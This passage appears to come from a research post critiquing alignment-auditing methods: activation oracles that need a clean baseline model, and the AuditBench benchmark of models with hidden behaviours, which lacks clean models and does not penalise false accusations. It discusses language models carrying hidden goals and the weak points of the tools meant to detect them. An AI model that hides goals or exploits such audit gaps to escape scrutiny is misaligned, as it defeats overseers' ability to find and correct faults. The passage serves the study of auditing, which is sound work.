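Some tools also rely on a clean earlier version of the model. *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe…* reports that oracles rarely found a behaviour when their training started from a model that already had it. If a fault develops gradually or during pretraining, there may be no clean version to start from.

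Like Anthropic's game with human teams, AuditBench has no clean models. It also doesn't penalise nine wrong predictions if the tenth is right. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested an automated auditor on AuditBench models and on an untrained Llama. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor rarely concluded that the untrained model had no hidden behaviour. A tool that produces more suspicions could improve an AuditBench score while making a real audit less reliable. Adding clean models and penalising false accusations would reveal this.
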